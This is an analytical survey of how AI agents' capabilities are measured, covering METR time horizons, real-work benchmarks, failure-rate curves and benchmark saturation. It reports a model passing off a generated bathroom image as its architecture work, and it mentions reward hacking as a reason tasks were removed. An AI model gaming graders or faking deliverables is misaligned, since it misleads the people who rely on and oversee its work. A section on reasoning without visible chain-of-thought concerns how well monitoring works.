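More realistic tasks usually take more human time to grade. Once a task has a scoring program, METR can test another agent on it with little human effort beyond checking for cheating. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took 11.4 minutes per project on average, so evaluating each of the 230 private projects three times takes about 130 hours per agent. GDPval's graders made nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, or 1,980 per model. At over an hour each, these comparisons take about 2,000 hours of expert time.

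AI judges would be much cheaper than human evaluators, but so far they have been too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as human evaluators did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges are often bad at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them.

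Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes much of the messiness of an ordinary job. Both give the agent everything it needs at the start and accept one submission, and the agent can't ask questions or get feedback. That is fairly realistic for freelance projects but less so for office work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

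APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, deliberately adds some mess to its banking, consulting and legal tasks. They come with folders full of duplicate and unrelated files. An AI marks the results against a list of required facts. But Brand and Burnham point out that the designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work.

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders judge how realistic they are, but also lets AI companies train on them, even by accident. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Mazeika and colleagues published only 10 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Brand and Burnham had little evidence when they tried to explain why the projects take people so long. Even when a project is kept private, the client may have put the finished work online. Agents on the Remote Labor Index can browse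 the web, so the researchers block sites known to contain the solutions. About 5% of GDPval's public tasks, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, are set at a time that has now passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened.

Buying old projects is a cheap way to get realistic tasks, because a client has already paid for the work. METR has to pay for more of the work itself. Rein guessed that the human baselines for HCAST cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said creating the tasks was harder and more expensive. However, the only record of how long an old project took is what the freelancer remembers or chooses to report. Brand and Burnham were somewhat reassured because the reported hours match the projects' prices fairly well.

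Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that benchmarks should not choose tasks by share of GDP or by occupation, because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth paying for. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026, the same month Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Neither score is an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

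## Is human time a good measure of what AI finds hard?

METR's formula assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. If length made no difference, as on the Remote Labor Index, there would be no time horizon to measure. If some doublings added more difficulty than others, AI systems would still have time horizons, but doubling a horizon might take a large improvement at some lengths and almost none at others.

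### A flat stretch in METR's own tasks

In software, longer tasks are clearly harder for AI on average. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested whether difficulty also rises evenly with task length. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January 2026 suite.

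The logistic formula treats difficulty as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which can be steep in one place and flat in another. They didn't allow it to slope downward, so a longer task could never count as easier, but otherwise the data determined its shape. Their simpler version is

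*log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)*

where t is the human time, α is the AI's ability, β is a constant, and f is the spline that converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with the same slope for every AI. All 26 systems share one f, so weak and strong systems both help to determine it. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate spline to each system, which predicted no better than straight lines.

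The fuller version adds item response theory, which estimates a task's difficulty from which AI systems solved it. Human time gives only the expected difficulty, so two ten-minute tasks can differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to be harder or easier than expected together. When METR ran the same AI several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If length alone determined the chance of success, that would have happened in only about 60%. Much of what makes a task hard for a particular AI is therefore unrelated to how long it takes a person.

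The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so equal distances on METR's chart can represent unequal gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours both multiply a time horizon by ten. But an AI that succeeds on half of all 3-minute tasks already succeeds on almost half of 30-minute tasks, because they are hardly any harder for it, and a slight improvement will raise its time horizon to 30 minutes. To get from there to 5 hours, it has to become able to do work that is much harder for it.

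To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their formulas to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

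For the strongest systems, the old and new estimates are nearly the same, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise recent time horizons. It matters more for the history of the trend, because the leading models' time horizons were rising through the range where added task length lowered their success rate least. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1 had reached about 39 minutes by the end of 2024.

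Kwa and colleagues saw people spend time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI. This may partly explain why a 30-minute task is no harder for an AI than a two-minute one, but nobody has tested it.

### Two plots for checking the scale

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside any set of time horizons. One, the time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task as a point, with human time on the horizontal axis and difficulty estimated from AI results on the vertical axis. The spline runs through the points, inside a band that shows how far a new task might fall from it. A dashed reference line has the slope at which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Where the spline is flatter than that line, human time is a poor predictor of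 what an AI will find hard. In METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

The other plot shows each AI's chance of success by release date, with a separate curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If human time is a good indicator of what AI finds hard, the curves should be well separated. In METR's data, the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks stay close together for the whole period, so each AI was about as likely to succeed at one length as at the other. The ordinary time-horizon chart doesn't show this, because it records only when each curve crosses 50%.

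Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, which involves no conversion into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how software ability has grown, even where the hours on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

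### METR's comparison across fields

METR had already tried the measure outside its own suite. In July 2025 its researchers Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which covers nine benchmarks, including contest mathematics, competitive programming, science questions, computer use, self-driving and questions about videos. They needed some evidence of how long people take on each benchmark's tasks, and often had only a model's overall score, not its result on each question. In those cases they estimated the time horizon that would produce that score on tasks of those lengths. The results are rougher than METR's measurements on its own suite.

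Time horizons grew exponentially in every field, with a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months, so software's growth rate was not unusual. The horizons themselves varied much more. They were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming, but far shorter in visual computer use. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a computer screen, as an example of short tasks that are hard for AI. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best AI systems of the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

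The benchmarks also differed in whether the time people needed for a task predicted its difficulty for models. In contest mathematics and coding, problems that took people longer were much harder for models. On questions about videos, models did nearly as well with long videos as with short ones. A person can often answer a question about an hour-long video by skipping to the right scene, and a model takes in the whole recording at once. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure for this kind of task.

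Mathematics is one of the fields where human time works better as a measure of what AI finds hard. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical programming problems, and found it a robust way to describe the results. The paper still treats the time horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not fixed properties of a model, because they depend on which people set the human times and which problems are included.

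### Ordinary office tasks

The largest test outside software shows the weakest relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard AI finds it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to over 6,000 kinds of work task from the O*NET database. They kept only tasks that had a substantial text component and on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. People with experience of the job said how long each task takes and rated the answers of 41 language models from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

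When tasks were ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to a little over 53%. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's success curve would drop from 60% to about 19% for the same increase in length. Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero in roughly half of the broad occupational groups they studied.

Some of this flatness may come from errors in the human times, which the workers reported from experience. Random errors would weaken any relationship between time and difficulty. But the slope is about seven times shallower than GPT-5's on METR's suite. Errors alone could produce that difference only if they made up roughly six sevenths of the variation in reported times, which seems too much for tasks that ranged from under a minute to over a week.

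A shallow slope makes a time horizon extremely sensitive to other choices. For answers that needed no edits, the fitted curve is

*log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t*

with t in minutes. It crosses 50% at about 100 hours. If the answer has to match the quality of an average worker, the numbers become 0.57 and 0.26, and the curve crosses 50% at about 2.6 hours. If it has to be better than an average worker's, the crossing point is a fifth of a second. The overall success rates at these three standards were 60%, 50% and 27%, which are all informative. The time horizons are close to useless, since no one would conclude from them that AI can do two weeks of work but can't do a second of it well.

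Growth rates have the same problem. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates. Over the same period, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve only every two to three years. Both descriptions are correct because, when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models reach a given rate, even though the chance of a usable answer improves only moderately.

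The standard of quality causes a related problem in WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark for which language models guessed the human times. Its 50% time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. The pass marks range from scores of 25% to 95%, and each has its own predicted human time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that GPT-5's time horizon was shorter at higher pass marks, whereas it would be about the same at every mark if human time captured difficulty.

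The benchmark's creator suggests a reason that would apply beyond WeirdML. Two tasks might each take a person a day, one because it needs a brilliant insight but little code, the other because it needs a lot of routine code but no insight. An AI that writes code quickly has a huge advantage on the second. The creator's own time predictions made the gap between pass marks wider, so the gap isn't simply a result of language models overestimating the hardest cases. Without any timed human attempts, though, it is hard to say how large the real gap is.

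### Cybersecurity

Human time should measure difficulty about as well in cybersecurity as in software, because the two fields are so close. Three groups have measured time horizons for breaking into systems. Peters (2025) made the earliest attempt, in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, followed with a larger study in 2026, summarized in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks its own series, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

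| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five benchmarks, 0.5 seconds to 25 hours | 291 tasks | Self-contained tasks of up to 12 hours |
| Human times | Estimates, mostly made with AI help | Testing with ten security professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated by experts |
| Time horizon | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | About 3 hours at 50% (best models of February 2026) | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
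| Doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The three doubling times agree well, and AISI calculates a similar figure of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The time horizons, however, are inconsistent. They rise thirtyfold in about eight months, from 6 minutes to 3 hours, whereas a doubling time of five months would produce only a threefold rise. Most of the difference must come from how the studies were set up. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists the likely weak points of the first study. Each model had a single attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text.

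The number of tokens a model may use also has a large effect on its measured time horizon. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus Research estimated time horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 when each could use two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose to 10.5 hours. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

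AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. It still uses them because human times are more objective than alternatives such as asking someone to rate difficulty. AISI's estimate of how long time horizons take to double stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out, but it varies more with when AISI calculated it. In November 2025 the estimate was 8 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

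### Reasoning without written steps

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Developers read this text to catch dangerous plans, so they want to know how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from reasoning in writing first. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes. Time horizons measured this way had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (with a wide confidence interval of 167 to 691 days), roughly half as fast as METR's time horizons for software.

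Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without using people. They gave each question to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it needed for a correct answer. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could handle questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. Many of the human times were measured or estimated from human attempts, a quite different source, yet the two measures give similar rates of growth. This agreement is some of the better evidence that human time tracks a real difference in how much thinking a question takes.

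The measurement stopped working with the next generation of models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* repeated the tests on 37 of the benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the standard fit gave a 50% time horizon of 2.5 hours and an 80% time horizon of one minute. The two usually differ by a factor of four to six on METR's suite, but here the factor is 150, because the model's success rate hardly falls as questions take people longer.

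To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, and they concluded that the true value was probably between 8 minutes and an hour. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and that on the existing data it might well succeed on half of those lasting two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined time horizon without written reasoning, which seems right because the upper end of the published range depends on invented results.

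Astra's time horizon varied widely between benchmarks, which the combined figure doesn't show. Where one could be calculated, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. The median was 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure, but it excludes the benchmarks that Astra had mastered. Depending on the calculation, Astra's time horizon was anywhere from no longer than GPT-5.5's to fifty times as long. The plain scores were much less ambiguous, as Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

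### Where human time works

Human time is a useful scale of difficulty when longer tasks mostly have more steps that depend on one another, as in software, contest mathematics and much of cybersecurity. An error in an early step spoils the later ones, so both people and AIs find longer tasks harder. Mertens and colleagues explain their flat curves in a similar way, with the slope reflecting how many steps must be done in sequence. But a worker may spend four hours on a report because there is a lot to read and type, and a model can do both in minutes.

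Human time fails as a measure of difficulty for AI when a task takes people a long time but is easy for an AI, such as watching a video, searching a long text or writing routine code. It also fails when people do a task quickly because of an ability they hardly notice, such as seeing where a button is. In fields where this happens, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks is easier to interpret than a number of hours, and it can be reported separately for short and long tasks.

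Even in fields where the scale works, an hour of human work is not equally hard for AI in each. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, 38 hours on WeirdML and 3.2 hours on Lyptus Research's cybersecurity tasks. This is a problem for attempts to estimate human times without timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI results, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty corresponds to human time, and then predicts human times for benchmarks such as GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations. The predictions are sound only if difficulty corresponds to human time in the same way in accounting or nursing as in software. If it doesn't, a predicted time of two hours means that the task is as hard for AI as a two-hour METR software task, and a person might need ten minutes or all day to do it.

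## How does an AI's success rate fall as tasks get longer?

A company that wants an agent to issue refunds or change its servers without supervision can't accept a 50% success rate. It needs to know how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 90% or 99% of the time. That depends on how the success rate changes with task length below the 50% time horizon, where failures become rare and hard to measure. METR uses a logistic curve, but other curves fit the same results about as well and give very different answers at 99%.

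### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes, however far it has already got. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

*S(t) = 2^(−t/h)*

S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and the half-life h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Errors compound with each minute of human time, just as they do with each step of a multi-step task.

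Under this model, the time horizon for any success rate p is a fixed fraction of the 50% time horizon:

*time horizon at p = h × ln p / ln 0.5*

If an AI's chance of failure per minute is constant throughout a task, its 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% time horizon, its 90% time horizon about a seventh, and its 99% time horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine, as in 99.9%, divides the time horizon by ten. Ord calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the 80% time horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% one, and the 99% time horizon about four years after the 50% one. The model also explains why METR found the 50% and 80% time horizons growing at the same rate, because if the chance of failure per minute halves every seven months, every time horizon doubles in seven months.

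Ord judged by eye that the half-life curve fitted METR's 2025 results roughly as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable parameter instead of two, and he called for a formal test. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

A constant failure rate fits GPT-5 less well. Its half-life of 137 minutes implies an 80% time horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure, as tdo reported, was 25 minutes. On an eight-hour task, GPT-5 has a 9% chance of success on the half-life curve and 26% on METR's logistic curve. So GPT-5 seems to do worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and better on long ones.

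This comparison is weakened as evidence because METR takes the 80% figure from its fitted logistic curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves in March 2026, the 80% time horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%, while their 50% time horizons fell by up to 35%. If GPT-5's 80% time horizon were twice METR's figure, it would slightly exceed the half-life model's prediction.

A good fit also wouldn't prove that agents fail partway through a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits about as well. It treats each attempt like a chess game in which a longer task is a higher-rated opponent, so success rates can fall with length without the agent failing at any particular point. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h / (h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling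 the task's length then halves the odds of success.

*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) keeps the idea of sequential steps. Its model reproduces similarities between some AI models' results that METR's original analysis missed, but it does not explain similar patterns among the tasks.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The first evidence against the half-life model came from human results. METR's human baseliners had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half. The model therefore predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but the baseliners succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 90 minutes. Ord thought people might be better than AI at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the baseliners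 differed in ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each had a constant failure rate.

Survival analysis has a standard curve for failure rates that change over time, called the Weibull curve:

*S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)*

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. With κ = 0.7, for example, the failure rate drops by about 19% each time the elapsed time doubles.

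A Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 and s = 231 minutes has a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, the same as GPT-5's. Its 80% time horizon is about 27 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 25 minutes for GPT-5.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models keep making random mistakes.

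The human value of κ, 0.37, matches the baseliners' results on long tasks. At twelve hours, which is eight times their 50% time horizon, a Weibull curve with this value gives a 22% success rate, compared with 9% for κ = 0.6. On short tasks, a lower κ gives a lower success rate. At a tenth of the 50% time horizon, the rate is 74% with κ = 0.37 and 84% with κ = 0.6. The human figures also include people who gave up because they could earn more on another task, so they may be weak evidence of how people make and fix mistakes.

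These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

Claude Opus 4.5's results still puzzled Ord. Its 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, very long for its time, but its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes. Ord had expected the model to have a low κ, as humans do, which would explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord suspected that there was too little data on any one model to estimate κ reliably.

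The Weibull curve did not clearly fit better than METR's logistic curve. It fitted better for seven models and worse for seven, and Hamilton's combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. In March 2026, METR compared how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The Weibull and standard logistic curves did similarly well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

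### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Hamilton and Ord took a κ below 1 to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support this conclusion, because METR compares different tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average success rate will level off on long tasks even if no agent's failure rate ever falls. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

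Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that this is true at every length. The agent has a constant failure rate in each group, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
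| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

With a single half-life, a 71% success rate at one hour would fall to 6% at eight hours, but the average here is 25%. By eight hours the agent fails almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones, where its failure rate was low from the start. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the failure rate falls as the agent works. A Weibull curve drawn through the averages at one and eight hours has a κ of about 0.67, in the range Hamilton found for leading models. The curve comes within four percentage points of the other two averages.

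Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less can come from such a mixture of constant failure rates, though it may take many groups of tasks rather than two. The same is true of METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. These curves are also compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

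Tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. Among METR's tasks with lengths near GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time.

### What repeated runs and checkpoints can settle

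Running an agent several times on the same task helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in the risk per minute during a task. In the example above, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 84% for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones, or 55% on average. This equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds, because two one-hour attempts carry the same total risk as one two-hour attempt if the risk per minute stays constant.

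By the same reasoning, if failure rates are constant, the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon, whatever the mixture of tasks. If failure rates fall during a task, it should be even shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that it was only about 2.3 times shorter. This suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord inferred.

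Zhao's own analysis compared pairs of attempts and found no evidence of falling failure rates in either version of METR's data. The evidence for rising rates is less secure. In the main analysis of the January 2026 suite, results for nine of the ten leading models pointed clearly to a rising rate, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length, and that one attempt's outcome doesn't affect another's.

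A further assumption is that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. METR can't check this because it never runs the same task at two lengths, and it records only whether the agent succeeded at the end. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, attempted each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with another 24 steps added to the end.

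In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long version. Those steps were identical in both versions, so the longer task had made them harder. The same effect appeared in three more experiments, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

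The experiment tested small models on arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents writing software in METR's tasks. But it shows that success rates measured only at the end of a task aren't enough to determine how an agent's failure rate changes during the task. Zhao recommends that evaluators build tasks of different lengths that start with the same steps, and record whether the agent is still on track at fixed checkpoints.

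### Why METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon

The choice of curve makes little difference near 50%, but the curves separate at high success rates. For GPT-5, we can draw both a Weibull and a logistic curve through METR's two published figures and compare them with the half-life model:

| Success rate | Half-life | Weibull (κ = 0.67) | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 137 min |
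| 80% | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 8 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 14 sec | 29 sec |

When the Weibull and logistic curves share two points, their 90% time horizons are nearly the same, but their 99% time horizons differ by a factor of two. Ord reports that when each curve is instead fitted separately to all the results, the Weibull's 99% time horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on prior grounds, but he calls 99% time horizons "deeply uncertain".

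Evaluators could in principle choose between the curves with much more data. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of one length, an evaluator would need about 300 independent tasks of that length without a failure. METR's January 2026 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

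The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If one short task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, an agent that never makes a mistake will still score only 99%. Even at lower success rates, a few failures on easy tasks have a large effect on the time horizon. METR tried changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became much steeper.

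An AI may have no time horizon at some success rates. METR tried one curve that never rises above 99.5%, because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with that ceiling has no 99.9% time horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed that often. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, but a fixed ceiling would prevent that.

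### Using an agent when failure is costly

A 90% success rate requires tasks far shorter than the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, that meant under ten minutes of human work on tasks like METR's. A 99% success rate would have required tasks of somewhere between a few seconds and two minutes, a range too wide to plan around.

A longer 50% time horizon doesn't guarantee better results on short tasks. Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly 5 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% time horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. On these figures, a user with many half-hour jobs would have had no reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

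Repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every two-hour task, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But it consistently fails about a third of these tasks, so even unlimited attempts would solve only about two thirds. The user would also need a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked.

Consistency is useful to someone who needs the same kind of job done many times, since an agent may be very reliable on that job even if the job's length is near the agent's 50% time horizon. Testing the agent on the job itself can show how reliable it is, but a short trial proves little. After ten successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

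Zhao's experiments suggest that checking the work partway through helps on longer tasks. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of a 48-step chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate returned to that of a 24-step task. This works only if someone can verify the intermediate result, which is easier for a sum than for a half-finished program.

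## What happens when AI outgrows the longest tasks?

Even the 50% time horizon is hard to measure for the strongest models, because they fail too few of the tasks. Until November 2026, METR's suites had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. That was long enough for GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite. Its fitted curve predicts an 11% chance of success on a 30-hour task, so the suite's longest tasks were well within the range where it usually failed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. Those figures imply a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, so no task in the suite was long enough to show where it would fail nearly every time.

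### Why the estimate becomes unstable

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has hardly anything longer. To find the 50% time horizon, an evaluator has to extend the curve past the data, and the answer depends on how steeply the curve falls:

*time horizon = 4 hours × 2^(1.386 / β)*

The time horizon is about 20 hours with a slope β of 0.6, 27 hours with 0.5, and 44 hours with 0.4. If the suite had plenty of tasks between 10 and 100 hours, the model's results on them would settle which slope is right. Without them, the slope comes mostly from shorter tasks, including very short ones that have little to do with how the model would handle a week's work.

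The number of long tasks matters as much as their length. With a slope like GPT-5's, the success rate near the 50% point drops by about 14 percentage points each time tasks double in length. If an evaluator has 14 independent tasks of about the right length, the margin of error on the success rate is about 26 points, which makes the time horizon uncertain by a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. With 31 tasks, the factor is about 2.4. Reducing it to 1.5 would take about 140 tasks. By these rough figures, a suite with more than 200 tasks can still give a very uncertain result for a model near the top of its range if few of those tasks are long enough.

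Saturation mostly affects the upper limit of an estimate. A model that has completed many eight-hour tasks can clearly do such work, even if its ability on longer tasks is unknown. The upper end of METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours. METR did not think this reflected the model's real ability but could not rule it out. This is a serious problem for an organization that tests for dangerous capabilities, since it often needs to show that a model can't do something.

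### The January 2026 expansion

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on 29 January 2026. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the original study but had since passed quality checks, and removed 15 tasks, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though the human times for most of these were estimates. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task itself, its human time or both, so within a year of first publishing results it had dropped or revised 40% of its original tasks. Common reasons for removing or rewriting a task were a confusing description, a faulty scoring program or an easy opportunity for reward hacking.

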